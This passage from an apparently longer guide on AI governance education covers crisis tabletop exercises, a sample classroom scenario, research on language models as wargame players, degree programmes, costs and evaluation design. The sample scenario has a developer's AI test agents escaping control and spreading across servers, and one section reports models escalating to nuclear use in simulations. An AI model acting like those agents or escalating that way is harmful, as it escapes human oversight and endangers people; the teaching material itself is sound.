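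RAND has run many more exercises since. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. RAND now claims hundreds of simulations on the website for its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* may be a better source for students who will work in state or local government, because local officials could be the first to face the unrest in that scenario.

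Exercises at universities tend to be one-off events. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes a half-day exercise in April 2025 in which, unusually, students wrote the scenario and faculty played it. After an invented report of AI-enabled pathogens spreading in Central Asia, the player representing China closed the country's borders and brought back lockdowns. The student director said this "tells us so much about how unprepared countries might react", though it is better evidence of how one academic reacted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a Johns Hopkins SAIS symposium the same month, where participants played American agencies and China in a scenario about a possible loss of control at an AI company.

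### Designing an exercise

The designer should start with one learning aim, such as "decide what a government can safely do before it knows who attacked it". The Georgia Tech exercise combined a possible bioattack, cyberattacks, tension over Taiwan and companies' profit motives. That is enough material for half a day, but too much for a two-hour class to discuss properly.

Each role needs an interest that conflicts with someone else's and a fact that others would want to know. *Congress vs. Evil Inc.*, a game used at Virginia Tech and described in *Educating a Responsible AI Workforce* (Weichert and Eldardiry, 2025), provides both with very few rules. Only the company's players learn why it opposes a proposed AI regulation. They secretly give "bribe cards" to members of Congress, and a large enough bribe forces a member to vote against the regulation. Each member may ask the company's chief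 executive a question or make a statement before Congress votes. Voters can remove one member per turn.

The voters' role didn't work as well as the others. Voters were meant to want good regulation, but their role didn't specify how strict they wanted it to be, so they removed fewer members than they might have. Adding a sentence about this to each voter's card would probably fix the problem. Designers should check every role for the same problem by asking what its player would do in the first five minutes.

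Timed events come next, and each should force at least one team to reconsider a decision, as the news about AI agents does in Robot Insurgency. Instructors can cut any event that only makes the situation more frightening.

The designer then decides how to judge moves. A facilitator's judgment is flexible, but students may suspect favouritism. Fixed rules are fairer but can't cover everything students think of. As a compromise, the instructor can call each uncertain action likely, even or unlikely, and then roll a six-sided die. A likely action succeeds on a three or higher (67%), an even one on a four or higher (50%) and an unlikely one on a five or higher (33%). The instructor should announce the odds before rolling so that students can object.

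At least a quarter of the time should go to the debrief, the discussion after play ends. It is the easiest part to lose because students want another turn. Instructors can protect it by scheduling it as a fixed block and stopping the game on time, even if a crisis is unresolved.

Grades should depend on a written reflection and not on who won. Luck affects the result, and some roles are easier than others. Students who want to win may also avoid admitting mistakes, which are what they most need to examine. An 800-word reflection could be worth 20 marks:

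- What the student's team knew when it made one important decision: 5
- Whether the decision was sensible given that information, even if it turned out badly: 7
- What a real government, company or regulator could legally have done: 5
- One assumption in the scenario that the student doubts: 3

### A two-hour exercise for 20 students

This exercise borrows its central problem from Robot Insurgency but divides the players into six teams. The countries are invented so that students can't just repeat what they already think of the United States or China. The two governments have an incident channel like the one announced in September 2026.

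| Team | Students | What it wants | What only it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | 5 | To restore services and look in control | The rival moved warships two days ago |
| Rival government | 4 | To avoid blame without looking weak | The ships are on a planned exercise, and its own banks are having the same failures |
| Developer A | 3 | To complete a share sale next week | It lost contact with some test agents last night |
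| Developer B | 3 | To win A's government contracts | Last week it suspended a customer for using its model against banks |
| Regulator | 3 | To find the cause without exceeding its powers | It has enough staff to inspect only one developer per turn |
| Press | 2 | To publish first and be right | It has an unverified message about the missing agents from an employee of A |

Both developers are based in the home country. At the start, the facts fit an attack by the rival, an accident at A or a crime by B's former customer, and no team knows enough to choose between them.

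| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Rules and role sheets; each team writes down its aim |
| 10–30 | Event 1 and first turn |
| 30–35 | Results |
| 35–53 | Event 2 and second turn |
| 53–58 | Results |
| 58–75 | Event 3 and last turn |
| 75–80 | Results; the instructor reveals every team's private facts |
| 80–85 | Students write alone about one decision they would change |
| 85–120 | Debrief |

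**Event 1.** Payment systems and three hospitals' booking systems stopped working at 6 a.m. Investigators have found AI agents moving between the computers but don't know who sent them.

**Event 2.** The agents have reached a power company, and a patient has died after an ambulance went to the wrong hospital. Some of the agents' code resembles the output of B's model. An anonymous account says the rival's army is responsible.

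**Event 3.** Investigators have traced the agents to A's test. Copies are running on rented servers in both countries and will spread again unless the two governments shut them down together.

Teams can talk to each other freely during a turn. By the end of the turn, each team must hand in one action on paper, naming who will act and what power they have to do it. The press hands in a headline. An assistant can handle the actions that need a die roll while the instructor announces the others.

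At the end of the first two turns, every student also writes down the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the rival is responsible.

The joint shutdown in the last turn starts as likely to succeed. Its chance of success drops one step for each hostile act by either government, down to unlikely, but a team can cancel the effect of one act by sharing a private fact with the other side. If the home government expelled the rival's ambassador in the first turn and blocked its ships in the second, the chance would fall from 67% to 33%. If the rival then admitted that its banks were failing too, the chance would rise to 50%.

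The instructor should begin the debrief by asking students to drop their roles, so that nobody keeps defending a fictional company. These questions should fill 35 minutes:

1. What did your team believe after the first turn, and which fact persuaded it?
2. Who had information that would have changed another team's decision, and why did they keep it?
3. Which actions would have made sense whoever was responsible?
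4. How sure should a government be before it retaliates?
5. Which laws would have made Developer A speak up sooner?
6. What would you have wanted in place six months earlier?

The written estimates help with the fourth question. Suppose students agree that punishing an innocent rival would be nine times as bad as failing to punish a guilty one. Retaliation then makes sense only if the chance of guilt, p, is greater than 9 × (1 − p), which means above 90%. If the students playing the home government retaliated when their average estimate was 60%, they should explain why.

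If students say that investigators would never take so long to find the source, the instructor can remind them that OpenAI took nine days in the Hugging Face case.

### Whether simulations teach

The evidence from political science teaching is mixed. Frederking (2005), in *Simulations and Student Learning*, found that American government students who took part in a simulated Senate did better in exams than students in classes without one. In *Do Role-Playing Simulations Generate Measurable and Meaningful Outcomes?*, Raymond (2010) found that an international relations simulation had no statistically significant effect on exam scores or on students' ratings of the course. In *Building Knowledge?*, Krain and Lantis (2006) tested students before and after either a simulated global summit or more traditional teaching. Both groups learned, and the simulation had no clear overall advantage.

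Studies like these often compare whole classes, so the students may have differed from the start. Exams also test mostly knowledge, while a crisis exercise is meant to improve judgment and negotiation. A simulation might improve these skills without changing exam scores, but its supporters still have to show this. *Political Simulations* (Baranowski and Weir, 2015), a review, found some evidence of benefits but too few rigorous tests.

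The closest evidence for AI policy comes from the Virginia Tech module that included *Congress vs. Evil Inc.* The students were taking a graduate machine learning course and most were in computing, so the results may not apply to law or policy students. The module was two 75-minute classes on AI ethics and policy, and the game was part of the second. Seventeen students answered a survey before the module and 13 answered one after it.

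| Students who said they | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Could discuss AI regulation well with others | 41% | 62% |
| Could implement AI policies in their work | 59% | 69% |
| Were interested in an AI policy career | 18% | 38% |

The change in the last row is from three students to five, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The surveys were anonymous, so Weichert and Eldardiry couldn't tell whether any individual had changed. Attendance wasn't compulsory, and students who disliked the module may not have stayed to answer. The questions measured confidence, not knowledge, and covered both classes together. The only evidence about the game itself is that the two students who named a favourite part both chose it, and that some students asked for better-balanced roles.

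In *The AI Policy Module*, Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) tested a longer version in a computing ethics course, with 44 survey responses before and 30 after. Answers to six of the 14 attitude questions changed significantly, but the statistical test treats the first survey's averages as exact, which makes the changes look more certain than they are. This version also added an assignment in which students tried either to break or to improve an AI model's safeguards, so its results can't be attributed to a game.

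An instructor with two sections of a course could run a fairer test. One section would do the attack exercise while the other spent the same two hours discussing the Hugging Face incident. A week later, every student would write a one-page briefing on a new attack, to be marked by a grader who didn't know the students' sections. The discussion section could then do the exercise too.

### Language models as players and advisers

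Language models could fill empty seats, play a rival state or advise a team. The best-known comparison of models with human players is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues. They had 214 national security experts, working in teams, play a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, respond to the same crisis.

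The models and the experts agreed on much of the overall response but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Results depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it chose the team's actions directly or first simulated a discussion among the players. Those discussions were poor because the simulated players hardly disagreed. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. This is a serious problem for teaching because a class needs a rival that follows its role sheet.

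Those models are now very old, and newer work suggests that a game's design matters a lot. Kenneth Payne found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* compares this result with its own simulations of a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, but used nuclear weapons when one side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, and the models wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu of options, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

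Researchers are also studying games with people and models on the same side. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies. The AI Futures Project has said it wants an online version of its exercise in which models play the other characters, so that it needs no facilitator. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* lists *The Great Awakening*, a teaching game that takes 45 to 60 minutes and in which AI judges the moves.

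For now, an AI model is safest in a small role. It can write extra news reports for the instructor to check before class. It can also advise one team, if the students write down their own decision before reading its advice and then explain any change. Running the same request ten times would show them how much the advice varies. A model shouldn't judge moves unless students can see and challenge its reasons. Otherwise, they may spend the class learning how to get favorable rulings from it.

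### Assumptions built into the scenario

Every scenario reflects its author's views about AI. Players in the AI 2027 exercise can change what governments do, but they start with a system that can already do much of an AI company's work, and AI progress speeds up from there. A dice roll may decide whether the system shares human values, but someone has to choose the odds. In Robot Insurgency, rogue agents turn out to be responsible however well the players investigate. A student new to AI could leave either exercise thinking that experts expect these events.

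The designers' aims differ. The Montréal announcement says the exercise should follow "the most plausible branch of the future", while Girven says RAND wants preparedness, not prediction. RAND's aim is easier to defend because an exercise, like a fire drill, can be useful even if the event it rehearses is unlikely. But a school that ran only exercises about unlikely crises would give its students a distorted idea of what usually goes wrong.

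Crisis games can also make conflict seem normal. They open with an attack, give people minutes to respond and leave out the years of dull work that might have prevented the attack. The border game in War on the Rocks used models as players, but it also suggests that instructing players to win a dispute can make war much more likely. Designers should check that no role sheet makes compromise count as failure.

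The 20-student exercise is also biased: it rewards governments that cooperate, because the last event requires a joint shutdown. An instructor can correct for this by running a second version with the same first two events but a different ending, in which the rival's intelligence service sent the agents, its warships are part of the plan, and the failures at its own banks are a cover story. Some of the trust that helped in the first version would be a mistake in the second. Half the students could play each version at the same time, in separate rooms and smaller teams, then meet for the debrief and explain to each other why the same early evidence deserved different responses.

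A third version could assume slower progress in AI. The agents would turn out to be ordinary malicious software, and the hospitals would have failed because they had ignored security updates for years. Students might be annoyed to learn this after an hour of negotiating over rogue AI, but real investigators sometimes have the same experience.

Other remedies need less preparation. The role sheets can list the scenario's main assumptions, and students can mark the ones they doubt before play begins. RAND sometimes ends by asking players what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis, which shifts their attention from retaliation to inspections, backups and reporting rules. An instructor could also open a later class with a budget meeting set six months before the attack, where students decide whether to pay for any of these measures when nothing has gone wrong.

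None of this can show which scenario is most likely. Two versions by the same author may share a mistake that nobody in the room notices, and students may remember the vivid one better than the plausible one. If ten classes play the same exercise and eight retaliate, the instructor has learned something about students and the role sheets, but very little about what a real cabinet would do.

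## Designing or choosing a degree, concentration or certificate

A school with several AI governance courses has to decide whether to leave them as electives or combine them into a credential. Most schools should start with a concentration, because it needs only a few new courses. Most applicants who don't yet have a professional degree would be safer with a general law or policy degree that includes AI courses. Schools publish very little about what happens to graduates of specialised programmes, so both recommendations rest mainly on costs and course lists.

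### What schools offer

The University of Oxford expects to admit the first students to its MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence in the 2027–28 academic year. Its law faculty and politics department will run the degree together. Over 12 months, students will study law and governance, learn computational methods, and work in mixed teams that build an AI or computational response to a real problem. They will also choose electives from either department.

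Lawyers can take an LL.M. instead. Georgetown Law's *LL.M. in Technology Law & Policy* requires 24 credits, or 20 for lawyers who trained abroad, and all but six must be in technology law. Students choose from more than 70 courses, so one could spend most of the year on privacy and antitrust and learn little about AI. Georgetown's *Master of Law and Technology (M.L.T.)*, a degree for non-lawyers, is not open to applicants for 2026–27. GW Law offers a 24-credit master's in privacy, data security and technology law, online or on campus.

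A concentration is part of a larger degree. Schiff, who teaches at Purdue, describes an optional concentration in AI technology policy and governance within the university's online master's in AI. It covers how governments make AI policy and how to evaluate whether organisations comply. Students in the master's also choose between a technical major and one in AI management and policy.

Certificates are shorter than degrees. Rutgers University–Newark's *AI Governance and Policy Certificate* consists of three graduate courses, which students can count towards the school's MPA if they later enroll. Taking the certificate first lets students find out whether a longer degree would be worthwhile before they commit to one.

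Syracuse offers undergraduates an 18-credit minor in AI policy, which enrolled its first students in autumn 2025 (Ruddy, *New AI Policy Minor to Grapple With Analytical, Ethical Questions*, 2025). Students in the university's new AI major must also take a minor, and policy is one of the options listed in Syracuse University's *5 Things to Know About the University’s Newest AI Degrees* (2026).

Several other schools have announced programmes recently:

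- **Harvard Kennedy School** is adding a technology policy concentration to its MPP, according to Harvard Gazette's *How AI may change public policy, how we lead* (2026).
- **Imperial College London** will start an MSc in AI, Economics and Policy in September 2027. FE News' *Imperial launches first master’s degree* describes a joint programme of its business school and computing department.
- **The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government**, in Dubai, launched a master's in innovation management and AI governance in May 2026. Khaleej Times' *UAE's MBR School of Government launches world's first Master in AI governance* (2026) gives its length as 18 months full-time or two years part-time.

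In international affairs, Spain's IE University and Sciences Po in Paris opened a two-year dual degree in autumn 2024, according to Dogfinance's *IE University and Sciences Po launch a Dual Master Degree*. Columbia SIPA instead offers a concentration, *Technology Policy and Innovation*, which requires 15 credits from students in the 54-credit Master of International Affairs. Part of the concentration covers funding and running social enterprises, so an applicant interested in AI rules should check which courses would count.

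### Five programmes compared

"Not given" means that the school's main pages for the programme leave the information out, though another office may have it.

| | Oxford MSc | Georgetown LLM | Purdue MS, policy major | Rutgers-Newark certificate | Syracuse minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | Not given | 24, or 20 if trained abroad | 30 | 9 | 18 |
| Required technical courses | Computational methods | None named | 3 credits of AI fundamentals, plus a data or communication course | None separate from policy | One of five computing or data courses |
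| Required legal courses | Part of the law and governance stream | 18 credits of technology law, or 14 if trained abroad | None | AI regulation and compliance | None |
| Required policy courses | Part of the law and governance stream | Usually a 2-credit advocacy course | Two, on AI policy and on AI's effects on society | Two, on technology in public administration and AI in government | Three |
| Practical work | Group project | Advocacy course, externship, practicum or paper | 3-credit final project | Not given | None required |
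| Entry | Strong academic record; no law degree needed | Law degree | Bachelor's degree, 3.0 average, two years' work | Graduate application | Undergraduates in any major |
| Length | 12 months | One academic year, or up to three years part-time | Five terms at six credits a term | Not given | Part of a bachelor's degree |
| Price | £34,850 for home students, £52,630 for overseas | Not given | About $28,000 | Not given | Not given |
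| Graduate outcomes | None yet | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Credits mean different things in different countries. The Dubai degree has 180 credits, as a normal British master's does. That is six times as many as Purdue's degree has, but the Dubai degree is not six times as large.

The last row, on graduate outcomes, is the most worrying. Oxford has no graduates yet, and Syracuse's minor is too new to have many, but Georgetown's LLM took its first students in 2020 and could report on several classes. Some schools use general labour market figures instead. The Maxwell School's *AI Policy Undergraduate Minor* advertises 56% higher wages for workers with AI skills, but that group includes experienced engineers, so the figure doesn't show what a 22-year-old with a minor will earn.

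### How a school can design one

Planning should start with jobs. Suppose a public affairs school wants to train people who review AI systems before state agencies buy them. Someone at the school could collect 20 recent job adverts, call five people who do this work, and list the tasks they describe. The school could also estimate how many such jobs open each year that its graduates could get. If there are about 15, a class of 40 is too large, unless most of the students already work for an agency.

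The designer then turns the tasks into a list of competences and checks which courses already teach them. The result for this invented school might be:

| Competence | Existing course | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a vendor's test results | Core statistics | Two sessions on AI tests |
| Finding out which laws apply | None | A new course |
| Writing contract terms | Procurement elective, every second year | Running it every year |
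| Assessing effects on the public | Programme evaluation | A new assignment |
| Explaining a decision to an agency head | Core policy writing | Nothing |

The school needs only one new course, so a new degree would be hard to justify. A degree makes more sense if students need more new courses than an existing degree's electives can hold, or if the people who want the training can't get into the existing degree. Oxford's MSc, for example, will admit people without law degrees, though some of its law electives may require previous legal study.

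Finding teachers is often harder than choosing the courses. If a 30-credit degree consists of ten courses that each run once a year, and a professor teaches four courses a year, the school needs two and a half full-time professors, even if nobody takes leave, while a four-course concentration needs one. Harvard Kennedy School hired two professors of AI and policy while it was planning its concentration. One of them, Stephen Casper, will teach methods courses as well as electives on AI governance, so he can still teach a full load if demand for the electives falls.

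Purdue is building a concentration in AI auditing from four courses. They cover how organisations govern AI, how to audit their use of it, technical tests for fairness and privacy, and preparation for a professional auditing certificate. This is a good example of designing a concentration for a specific job. The course on organisational governance depends less on one person than most courses do, because either Schiff or Shankar can teach it.

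Schools can test demand with one course before building anything larger. Oxford's degree grew out of the joint law and computer science course that the university had run for six years, according to its Faculty of Law. Harvard Kennedy School is starting with a concentration and will only consider a technology policy degree later. Georgetown's master's, which opened in 2020 and is now paused, is a reason for caution. Georgetown doesn't explain the pause, but its loss is smaller because students in its other degrees take many of the same courses.

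Before opening a degree, the school should decide what would make it close the degree. For instance, it could set a minimum of 15 new students a year and promise to run every required course until the last class graduates, so that applicants know what they are risking.

### How an applicant can check a programme

Applicants should read a program's required courses first, because its title can leave much of the content open. Purdue University's *Courses & Faculty* lists four courses on applications of AI, and students in the policy major must take at least one. Two are about public policy or governance, but the others are Marketing Analytics and Technology-Driven Business. A student could meet the requirement without taking either policy course, and would then graduate with two compulsory courses on AI policy and society and none on law.

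Course lists can also contain mistakes. Purdue University's *Master of Science in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires policy students to take a non-technical introduction to AI, but the course it lists for them is the same "advanced" one for technical professionals that it lists for machine learning students. This is probably a copying error, since Purdue says elsewhere that the policy major needs no programming background. An applicant who can't code should still get written confirmation of that.

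Applicants also need to know who teaches each required course and how often it runs. Some universities make this easy to find. Columbia University's public listing for *AI for Policymakers* names Neal Parikh as the spring 2026 instructor and gives an enrollment cap of 25. An applicant could check earlier terms to see how often the course has run, then ask how many students want those 25 places and who gets priority.

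Syracuse University's *AI Policy Minor* requires PAI 300, a "Selected Topics" course that counts only when the topic is AI policy. In spring 2026, Reilly taught AI policy under the numbers PAI 400 and 600. The university may well accept that course in place of PAI 300, but a student should ask before registering. The minor's two electives can be almost any upper-level course in several departments, including courses unrelated to AI.

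Foreign lawyers may also need a degree that leaves room for bar requirements. Georgetown says its LLM students can meet the course requirements for the New York bar, but that doing so takes careful planning. Fourteen of their 20 credits go to technology law, which leaves only six for bar subjects that don't also count as technology law.

Finally, applicants should ask for placement data that include at least the number of graduates, how many answered the survey, their job titles and employers, and how many already had the same job before they enrolled. That last number matters for part-time programmes, where a graduate's good job may have nothing to do with the degree. In 2020, Johns Hopkins SAIS reported that 92% of surveyed graduates of its general two-year degree had jobs within six months, with 46% in the private sector and 30% in the public or multilateral sector. A specialised programme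 should publish at least that much, plus the number of graduates who work on AI governance. If it is too new to have data, the applicant could ask to speak to two current students whom the school didn't choose.

### What a year of study costs

The largest cost of a full-time master's is often the salary that a student gives up. Take a worker who could spend a year on GW Law's master's or earn Purdue's 12-credit certificate while keeping a job. GW Law puts its tuition at about $65,760. Purdue University's *Governance and Policy for AI and Data Technology Graduate Certificate* lists no price, but Fortune gives about $28,000 for the university's 30-credit online master's. At the same rate, the certificate would cost:

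- $28,000 / 30 credits × 12 credits = $11,200

The table bases lost earnings on the $141,000 average salary reported in Purdue University's *Master of Science*. Purdue took this figure from 2024–25 job-market data, not from its own graduates, and it is probably too high for most people in policy jobs.

| | Master's, full-time for a year | Certificate, while working |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition | $65,760 | $11,200 |
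| Lost earnings | $141,000 | $0 |
| Total | $206,760 | $11,200 |

For someone who earns $70,000, the master's would cost $135,760 including lost earnings, which is $124,560 more than the certificate. To recover the difference in ten years, they would need the master's to raise their pay by about $12,500 a year more than the certificate would, before tax and interest. These totals leave out fees, and they overstate the lost earnings of anyone who works during the summer or would have paid a lot of tax on the salary.

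The comparison isn't entirely fair to the master's, which has twice as many credits. GW Law's students can also study part-time and keep their jobs, which would avoid most of the lost earnings. But tuition, at $2,740 a credit, would still be almost three times Purdue's estimated rate.

Purdue usually runs the certificate's required online courses in seven or eight weeks, half the length of a normal term. If each credit takes 42.5 hours, as Boston University's law school expects, a three-credit course would take 16 to 18 hours a week. A student with a job could finish in an academic year by taking one course at a time, but would have few free evenings.

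### A specialised degree or a general one

People who favour a specialised degree say that a few electives can't teach the subject properly. A student in Columbia's international affairs degree has 15 credits for the whole concentration, and AI is only part of that concentration. At Oxford, students will spend the full year on AI with classmates from law, policy and technical backgrounds, who may become useful contacts. They will also have industry mentors, and the degree's advisory board includes people from Google DeepMind and large law firms.

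Another reason to specialise is that time may be short. Jacob Gordon, a 2026 Harvard Kennedy School graduate who hopes to start an AI safety non-profit, told the Harvard Gazette that the world has a "small decision-making window" for AI. If he is right, a one-year degree could let someone start work while governments are still writing the main rules, whereas a three-year JD might take too long.

The best argument for a general degree is that it keeps its value if the field changes. A JD graduate can sit the bar examination and practise in any area of law. An MPP graduate who loses interest in AI can move to health or housing without explaining the name of the degree. The details of AI governance also go out of date quickly, as the chip export rules did in 2025, while knowledge of statistics and administrative law stays useful much longer. A new degree also has no alumni for students to contact,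 and nobody will graduate from the Oxford or Imperial programmes until 2028 at the earliest.

Employers may prefer the general degree because they already know what a JD or MPP involves, but there is hardly any evidence either way. *Syracuse University's new AI Policy minor helps students applying to jobs* (McVige) quotes one student, Hunter Tryloff, who says AI skills stood out to a few of the companies he applied to. But those companies may have wanted someone who can use AI tools, and they weren't choosing between a specialised degree and a general one.

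Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI governance becomes a separate profession. Privacy did, to some extent, and companies now hire people to work only on privacy. If the same happens with AI, a specialised degree could become the usual way to enter the field. But Jeremy Weinstein, the dean of Harvard Kennedy School, expects AI to affect every area of policy. If he is right, a hospital regulator may do better to hire a health expert who has taken three AI courses than an AI expert who has never worked on health.

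A 23-year-old with no professional degree should usually take the general degree and choose AI courses within it. The specialised master's suits someone who has a law degree or several years in government, particularly if an employer will pay the fees and hold the job open. The certificate is probably enough for someone who has a good job and wants to move into AI work at the same organisation.

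## Judging whether the teaching prepares future policymakers

Nobody appears to have shown that a course on AI governance leads students into policy work or improves the policy they make. The evidence is mostly satisfaction surveys, placement lists and testimonials. Even good placement data would show only where graduates went, and they might have gone there without the course. Four schools working together could find out much more for a few thousand dollars each.

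### How people get into AI policy

Congressional staff don't need a law or policy degree. *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's programme for its three-day course, lists 24 staffers due to attend that August. Three biographies mention a law degree, and three mention a master's in public policy, public administration or international affairs. The true counts may be higher, because some biographies name no degree. Charlie Mlcek was an undergraduate intern in an Ohio congressman's office, then an AI policy fellow with a House committee, and now leads the congressman's work on AI. A student who wants that career should probably look for a congressional internship before taking a third AI elective.

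Fellowships are another way into policy work, but they offer few places. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 technologists working for members of Congress and committees, nine of whom cover AI among other subjects. Most law and policy students wouldn't qualify because the scheme looks for technical experience. The Horizon Fellowship places people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies in agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years. Current students could apply for its 2027 cohort until 30 August 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowship, says it placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026 and planned to add 35 during 2026. Together, the two schemes therefore had about 50 places nationwide that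 year.

Graduates who want to join a federal agency can no longer apply to the best-known scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had recruited people with advanced degrees since 1977. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ended it in August 2025 through a rule, *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program*. OPM expected the closure to save at least $3.67 million a year, or about $11,000 for each of the roughly 330 fellows who would have finished the programme annually. OPM says agencies can find the same people through other schemes, such as the Pathways programmes for interns and recent graduates. Just Security's *Save the PMF Program or Risk Losing a Generation of Public Servants* argues for keeping the programme. Congress Docket's *A bill to establish the Presidential Management Fellows Program* describes a Senate bill that would put the scheme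 into law, but the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

The federal government says it wants young staff again. Fortune (2026) reports that 386,826 people left the federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026. About 7% of federal workers are under 30, compared with 22% elsewhere, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In July 2026, OPM told agencies that at least 33% of their outside hires should be early-career workers, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*. Because that target is a share, an agency could meet it with only three outside hires, one of them early-career.

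Many jobs at AI security institutes, such as the UK's, need technical skills. The institutes also need people to explain test results to ministers and negotiate with developers, which a law or policy graduate could do. At the UN, some governments fund junior posts for their own citizens, so an applicant's nationality can matter more than their courses. Companies and law firms hire far more law graduates than the institutes and these UN schemes combined, and a graduate who writes a developer's safety framework also affects AI policy. No one seems to publish how many people in any of these jobs took a course on AI governance.

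### Short courses for serving officials

Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026) is for mid- and senior-level staff who already work in Congress. It pays for their flights and lodging and does not accept temporary fellows. LegiStorm (2024) counted 24 attendees in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, based on names in travel disclosures.

The 2026 programme has 15 sessions, or about 15 hours, plus dinners and laboratory visits. One session is about governing AI, one about updating the law and one about making systems safe. The rest cover topics ranging from chips to schools and hospitals. Staff can question researchers directly, which is hard to arrange in Washington. They also hear from people with a stake in the rules, such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was listed as a dinner speaker.

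Every staffer who finishes Stanford's course gets a certificate, which shows that they attended, but the course descriptions mention no test. Stanford could better judge what staffers learned by giving them a flawed one-page memo to criticise on the first morning and another on the last afternoon.

### Four claims about a course

A school that says its course "prepares future policymakers" could be making any of four claims, and evidence for one does little to support the next.

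| Claim | What would support it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Students learn the material | Better scores than similar students who didn't take the course | Surveys of satisfaction and confidence, usually without a comparison group |
| They keep it | Another test months or years later | Apparently nothing |
| The course leads them into policy work | More such jobs than among similar students | Placement lists and testimonials |
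| Policy improves | Better rules or decisions because trained people were involved | A few documents that students contributed to |

The first claim is the easiest to test, but the studies of joint courses and the Virginia Tech policy game relied mostly on students' reports of how they felt. The better-controlled studies of simulations come from general political science courses. Instructors have exam results, but a final exam can't show how much a student knew at the start of the course.

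The second claim matters because students might not use what they learned until years later. A student who takes the course in 2026 and joins a regulator in 2029 will find that some of the laws have changed. It is worse to forget to ask when a reporting deadline starts than to forget how many days it allows, which anyone can look up.

The evidence for the third claim is weaker than it looks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service counts more than 80 placements, but these are posts that fellows hold during the fellowship, so the count doesn't show where they went afterwards. Even if most stayed in policy, some would have found policy jobs anyway, because the fellowship picks qualified, keen people. Comparing fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place would give a much better idea of what the fellowship adds.

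The fourth claim is the hardest to test. Trained staff can draft a good bill that never passes, and people who share the same facts may disagree about whether a new law is an improvement. Researchers might be able to test something smaller, such as whether a bill's definitions cover the systems its sponsor meant to cover. Schools shouldn't advertise that their teaching improves policy until someone has run at least a test of that kind.

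### Selection

Students who choose an AI governance course tend to be interested in the field already, so their later careers don't show what effect the course had. Suppose a school has 200 students, of whom 40 arrive wanting to work on AI policy. Whatever courses they take, half of those 40 will get a job in AI policy, as will 5% of the other 160. Thirty of the keen students and 20 of the others take the AI governance elective. Of the students who take it, 32% will get AI policy jobs, compared with 8% of those who don't, even though the course makes no difference.

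- Took the elective: (30 × 50%) + (20 × 5%) = 16 of 50, or 32%
- Didn't take it: (10 × 50%) + (140 × 5%) = 12 of 150, or 8%

The school could truthfully advertise that students who took the elective were four times as likely to go into AI policy, even though in this example the course had no effect.

Asking students about their career plans before the course lets the school compare keen students with other keen students. This only partly solves the problem, because two students may both tick "very interested" when one has already spent a summer at a think tank. Admission by interview or application essay makes the problem worse, since the instructor is choosing the students most likely to succeed.

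### An evaluation that four schools could afford

Assigning course places by lottery addresses selection bias. If 40 students apply for 20 places, the school draws 20 names and puts the rest on a waiting list. Both groups wanted the course, so any differences between them at the start should be due to chance.

All 40 then do the same task before the course and again at the end of term. They get 60 minutes, without AI or notes, to criticise a two-page memo that urges a governor to sign an AI bill. The memo contains eight planted mistakes, which might include claiming that a detector with 95% sensitivity is right 95% of the time, citing a vetoed bill as law, or proposing a duty that nobody enforces. Students get two points for each mistake they find and explain, and lose one for each correct statement they call wrong, so that they can't do well by objecting to everything.

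The study needs two memo tasks of similar difficulty. Half of each group starts with one task and half with the other, so that an easier second task isn't mistaken for learning. Instructors shouldn't see either task before the course ends, or they may teach the answers. Someone outside the course removes the names and dates and shuffles the scripts. Two markers from other schools then score each script without knowing who wrote it, when, or whether the writer took the course.

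The number of students needed in each group depends on how small a difference the study should be able to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around the average.

- To detect half a standard deviation: 15.68 / 0.5² = 63 students a group
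- With 20 students a group: d = √(15.68 / 20) = about 0.9

If memo scores have a standard deviation of four points, a gain of half a standard deviation is two points, or one more mistake found, which would be useful for a single course. Comparing a class of 20 with a waiting list of 20 can reliably detect only a gain of about 3.5 points or more, so it could easily miss a two-point gain. Schools would therefore have to pool classes. Detecting a two-point gain takes 63 people in each group who complete both tests. If a fifth of students skip the second test, the study has to start with 63 / 0.8 = 79 in each group, which is four schools with 20 places and 20 people waiting at each.

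Adjusting for each student's first score makes the comparison more precise. If first and second scores have a correlation of 0.6, the number of students needed in each group falls by 36%, from 63 to about 40. Nobody knows the correlation for this task yet, so it would be safer to plan for 79 than to rely on this reduction.

The cost depends mostly on marking. If each script takes 10 minutes, markers earn $40 an hour and every student gets $30 a test:

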